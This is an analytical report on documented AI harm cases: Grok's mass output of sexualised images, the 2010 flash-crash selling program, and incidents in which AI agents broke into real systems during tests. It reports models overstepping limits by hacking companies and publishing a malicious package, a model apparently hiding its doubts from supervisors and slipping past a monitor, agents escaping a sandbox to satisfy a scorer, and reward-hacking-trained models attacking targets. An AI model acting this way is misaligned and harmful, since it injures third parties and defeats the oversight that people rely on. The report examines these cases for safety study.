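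The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated the number of sexualised images at about three million. It classified 65 per cent of a random sample of 20,000 images from an eleven-day period as sexualised. It counted men and children as well as women, and included people in underwear or swimwear, which explains part of the difference between the two estimates.

The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the organisation estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that count is small, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) found that 2 per cent of another 20,000 images, mostly from late December, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the share in the organisation's sample, but Bouchaud's figure includes images of young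 people that were not sexualised.

The Center did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so these totals may include images of people who had asked for them. In a smaller study, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected roughly 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which requested nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported. Users also coached one another on what to ask for.

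Grok did no long-range planning here. Each task ended when Grok made the picture a user had asked for. The harm became enormous because a great many people asked, and Grok could make about 190 sexualised images a minute. The users did not need a common plan either. Many may have thought of their own request as a joke, but women still had to live with finding such pictures of themselves under their own posts.

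Before Grok, people could make fake images with photo-editing software or specialised "nudify" apps. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with that of Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual content, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A deepfake video usually takes more work than an edited photograph and is often more explicit, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But Grok removed the need to find a special website, learn a tool or look for an audience.

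Grok's users did not have to mislead it, unlike the hackers who used Claude. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that Grok would still generate sexualised images when users said explicitly that the people in them had not consented. Grok served its users' intentions and disregarded everyone else's interests, as an intent-aligned system without good values would. A missing or weak refusal is enough to explain this, without supposing that Grok wished to humiliate women.

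It is less clear whether the users acted against the developer's intent, as Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse requires. X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. But TechSpot reported that xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content the previous August, and Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the company had removed safeguards or never built them. She cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If she is right, the users supplied the harmful aims, but the company's choices had a large effect on how many of them Grok fulfilled.

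### How X and the regulators responded

The first apparent admission was a post on Grok's own account, quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026): "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The chatbot writes posts for that account, so this is weak evidence of what anyone at the company knew or was doing. An X spokesperson put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

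On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X said it would stop Grok's account from making images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that Grok's separate app and website continued to generate sexual content in private. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports that the company also restricted images of real people on the app and website after Ofcom approached it.

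Several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. According to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026), Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, took appropriate steps to keep people from seeing it and removed it quickly, and can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By mid-October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but not yet decided whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate the creation of images in the separate Grok service because of gaps in how the law covers chatbots.

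The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". By early December 2026, the European Commission had not concluded its investigation.

The EU also changed the law. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), it has since 2 December banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. Officials in both Britain and the EU are asking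 what the company did to prevent foreseeable harm, which they can answer without deciding whether Grok has motives.

### From recorded cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to show that people can direct an AI system to do serious harm, but a collection of cases cannot show how often they do it. If a developer reports 10 criminal groups one year and 30 the next, misuse may have tripled, or there may have been 50 groups in both years and the developer caught a larger share in the second.

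In September 2026, Anthropic published another report, *Countering misuse of AI*. The malware catalogue Malpedia links it to 37 labels like GTG-1002. This suggests that the espionage campaign was not a one-off, but the labels do not show how many attempts succeeded, how serious they were or how many Anthropic missed.

Developers write many of the reports on misuse because they hold the records of what users asked for. They also decide which cases to publish, and they may want to look vigilant, advertise what their models can do or avoid embarrassment. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, but suggests that the GTG-1002 case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too. This is plausible, but a case involving only Claude cannot confirm it. If someone runs a freely available model on their own computer, the developer may have no record of it.

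The evidence about Grok is better in this respect because its account posted the images publicly, so newspapers and researchers could count them without the company's help. They used different methods and produced estimates of the same order of magnitude. They could not count what people made privately in the app.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without AI. Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and says the group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so it could probably have attacked some of the same organisations anyway. Anthropic infers that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale, but a campaign by experienced hackers is little evidence of that. Uplift trials are a better way to test whether they could.

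The Grok episode comes closer to providing a comparison, because the number of images rose when the feature became popular and fell when X began charging for it. If most users had been determined to make such images, the fee would probably have deterred fewer of them. However, these figures cover only what Grok posted on X, and some users may have moved to its app or to other tools. Marsh also notes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X extends well beyond Grok. Grok probably greatly increased the number of these images, but some of the three million might have been made without it.

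Both cases fall well short of a catastrophe in Grey and Segerie's sense. The hackers stole data from a few organisations, and Grok's users humiliated many people, some of them children. The people giving the instructions did not want a catastrophe either. A government can use stolen secrets only while it still has a rival to use them against, and Grok's users wanted pictures. Their success therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if someone directed an AI system to cause a disaster.

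## Recorded cases in which nobody intended the harm

On 6 May 2010, a company used a computer program only to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The program followed its settings exactly, and it seems to have made prices fall much further.

### The selling program in the flash crash

Staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account of the flash crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It traces the crash to a large trader who started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* identifies the trader as the investment company Waddell & Reed and values the contracts at about $4.1 billion. The sale was a hedge, meant to offset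 losses on shares if the market fell.

According to the findings quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the trader set the program to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The rule relies on a busy market having plenty of buyers. That afternoon, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they soon resold the contracts. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the program responded to the rising volume by selling more.

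An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. If every buyer keeps what the program sells, its sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute, which is 9 per cent of all trading, including its own. If traders resell each contract it sells five more times within the minute, its sales settle at about 1,960, roughly twice as many, although no additional buyers want to keep the contracts. If traders resell each one eleven times, the program's sales keep growing.

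Share indexes already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 or 6 per cent in minutes, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). At the worst point, the Dow Jones average was down nearly 1,000 points and the market had lost $1 trillion in value. Prices then recovered almost as quickly, and the Dow ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

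The program followed a careless instruction to the letter, like the one in Wiener's bottle factory. The trader did not tell it to stop if the price fell too far. A person selling by hand would probably have paused, and WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the trader could have managed the sale personally or given it to a broker. The program multiplied a number by 0.09 and placed orders, so there is no need to suppose that it was conscious or hostile, or had a goal of its own.

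People have disputed how much of the crash the program caused. The two commissions expressed no view on their own staff's findings. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the findings did not convince everyone in the business, and suggests that the rapid passing of contracts between traders may be a misleading explanation. Investors were also nervous about Greek debt before the sale began. Financial Planning complained that the findings did little to clarify whether anyone had acted improperly. In 2015, American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market and contributing to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel).

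If Sarao's orders mattered, some of the harm came from deliberate wrongdoing. The evidence about the trader's instruction is therefore much firmer than the evidence about its effects. The program would have kept selling at any price, whoever started the fall.

### Three break-ins during hacking tests

A modern AI agent can interpret its instructions far more flexibly than the selling program could, but it can also be wrong about which environment it is working in. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company during a test, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic found six test runs in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, out of 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet.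 The six runs affected three organisations, and the two it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of what a model does when it comes across a real system, because in most of the runs the model may never have come across one.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and find hidden information. Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could search. In fact, the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, and neither company had noticed. The models also ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to its public products.

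In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into its fictional target and then found a real company with almost the same name. It broke in and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware, and the model used the company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation,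 partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

The third model was an internal research model. When it could no longer reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later identified the company as real and unconnected to the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models stopped. The company expressed "cautious optimism" but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

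### What would have stopped them

In September, the company published a much longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, changed a detail and recorded what happened next. The replays differed in length and method, so the percentages below can be used to compare how different changes affected one model, but not to rank the models.

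| Model | Change to the transcript | Replays in which it carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was a real, years-old business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the limits, three turns earlier | 60% |
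| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, immediately before | 10% |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | 0% |

Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission, but not to evidence that the company was real. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it usually said yes, but when they asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The model carried out a reasonable instruction in the false belief that it was authorised, and it almost never questioned that belief without prompting.

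What Mythos 5 did is harder to treat as an honest mistake. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion about 1 per cent of the time. Stronger hints made it much more likely to write that its target might be real, but not significantly less likely to proceed. Only a blunt statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. AISI found a similar bias in its own tests of the model.

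Mythos 5's run therefore falls between two of the routes to harm in the four-way table. Like the power-grid agent, the model had a false belief, but it seems to have kept that belief because doing so let it continue.

The replays also suggest that the research model stopped partly by luck. It stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays, each lasting up to ten actions. If every ten actions were an independent chance to stop, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43 per cent of the time. If its decisions were closely related, it might carry on indefinitely, and Anthropic does not know which is more likely. But when the researchers added an instruction that let it abandon a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. Like Opus 4.7, it acted on a false belief while carrying out a reasonable instruction, and the original test gave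 it no easy way to abandon the task.

### A faulty test or a faulty model?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly describes the incidents as a problem with how companies supply and run tests rather than four independent model failures. The argument has some merit, because a test environment without internet access would have prevented every break-in, and the models' instructions contained a false statement.

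But other models behaved differently in the same faulty test, and in replays of AISI's July incident, so the setup cannot fully explain what happened. When Anthropic replayed the point at which Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back every time. Newer models did not always do better, since Opus 5 almost never held back when the researchers replayed the research model's transcript in the same way.

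Anthropic also found a possible cause in its own training decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that were impossible to complete properly and that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The company worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and it chose the other version, which employees found much more usable and which it had also trained to ask fewer unnecessary questions. It now thinks that leaving those tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's reckless behaviour, though it has not found a single root cause.

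By September, Anthropic had withdrawn part of its earlier judgement. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness, which it thinks the faulty setup exposed.

### Looking for a goal of its own

Anthropic did not change its view that no model pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. Mythos 5's attempts to get money are a useful test of this view, because seeking money can easily look like ambition. The model sought money to get a phone number, which it needed for an email address, which it needed to open a PyPI account and publish the package that would lead it to the flag. When it couldn't get money, it found a way to proceed without it. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, in service of a goal that came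 from Anthropic.

A fourth incident, which Anthropic had missed in July, is even harder to explain by a wish to attack strangers, because the model tried eight times to stop. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also looked for other ways to complete the task, broke into an outside organisation's machine, and read one person's personal information. Anthropic's instruction was reasonable when it was given, but the model mistakenly believed that the machine was part of the exercise.

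The evidence about Mythos 5 is less reassuring, because the model may have played down its doubts to the people supervising it. It admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the researchers described the answer as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity also gave weak signs of doubts that it did not express, but those tools can produce false descriptions. If the model did hide its doubts, the aim of finishing the exercise is enough to explain why, and no second aim is needed. Hiding them would still be deceptive and would make the model harder to supervise.

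The model persisted even though nobody had instructed it to continue at any cost. In the replays, a reminder of the limits became less effective after just a few turns of the model's own activity. This looks more like a habit from training than a plan, but it can do just as much damage when the system has real tools.

### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that built the models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, notes that Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing expected to value it at more than $1 trillion. An operational failure would probably worry investors less than a model that reasons its way into attacking people. The researchers also relied heavily on AI models to classify the transcripts and could not check every result themselves.

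To its credit, the company revised its explanation in a way that made its models look worse, admitted that its tests before release had given no warning, and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine it. After discovering the fourth incident, it also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

That search may have missed other cases because it used Claude to review the transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and a model's written reasoning could mislead the reviewer. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 run, the system flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to wrongly treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the system flagged about half.

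An outside review would help. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to the transcripts and to employees for at least eight weeks. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular was conducting its own investigation in July. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. In November, METR published a report on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. That investigation does not seem to have produced any published findings by November. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could disclose in the November report, and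 the same could happen with its report on the incidents.

### Breaking out to satisfy a scorer

The incident that prompted Anthropic's search is harder to blame on a misunderstanding. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They knowingly exceeded their assignment to satisfy the program that scored the test. Unlike the Claude models, which had found an open connection to the internet, they had to break through a barrier. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised.

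Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack to see whether its own models would do the same. It made the technical steps easy so the test would measure willingness more than skill. None of the eight ordinary models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to earn high scores by cheating attacked it in 38 per cent of runs. This shows that training on tasks that reward cheating can make such an attack more likely, though it doesn't show how OpenAI's agents came to behave as they did. In such a case, the model would seek a high score because of training that people designed, even though nobody designed the attack.

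### Unintended actions in everyday tasks

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A later disclosure, described in Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, makes this less reassuring. The tasks were part of Anthropic's evaluations, not work for customers, but several had nothing to do with hacking.

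In one case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, to perform example tasks on random web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the form and sent the police a tip claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description. The police department said the message had been marked as spam and had not taken up any investigation time. This is another case of a model following a careless instruction literally. Filling in a form is a reasonable example task, and nothing in the reported instruction excluded forms that real detectives might read.

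In another case, Mythos 5 needed data from a state agency's website for a statistics task and obtained access without paying the required fee. The four-way table does not cover this case well, because the model was serving the person who set the task and the agency lost the fee. The closest match is probably a careless instruction, though it would be harsh to call someone careless for not telling the model to pay.

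Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security company NyxLab, had predicted more incidents of this kind after the July disclosure. He told Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, that the answer is increasingly to control what an agent is authorized to do and which of its actions need approval.

Anthropic has since stopped running some of the tests, moved others offline and restricted what its models can do with some of their internet tools. Moving a test offline prevents the model from sending the police a false tip through a live website, however it interprets its instructions.
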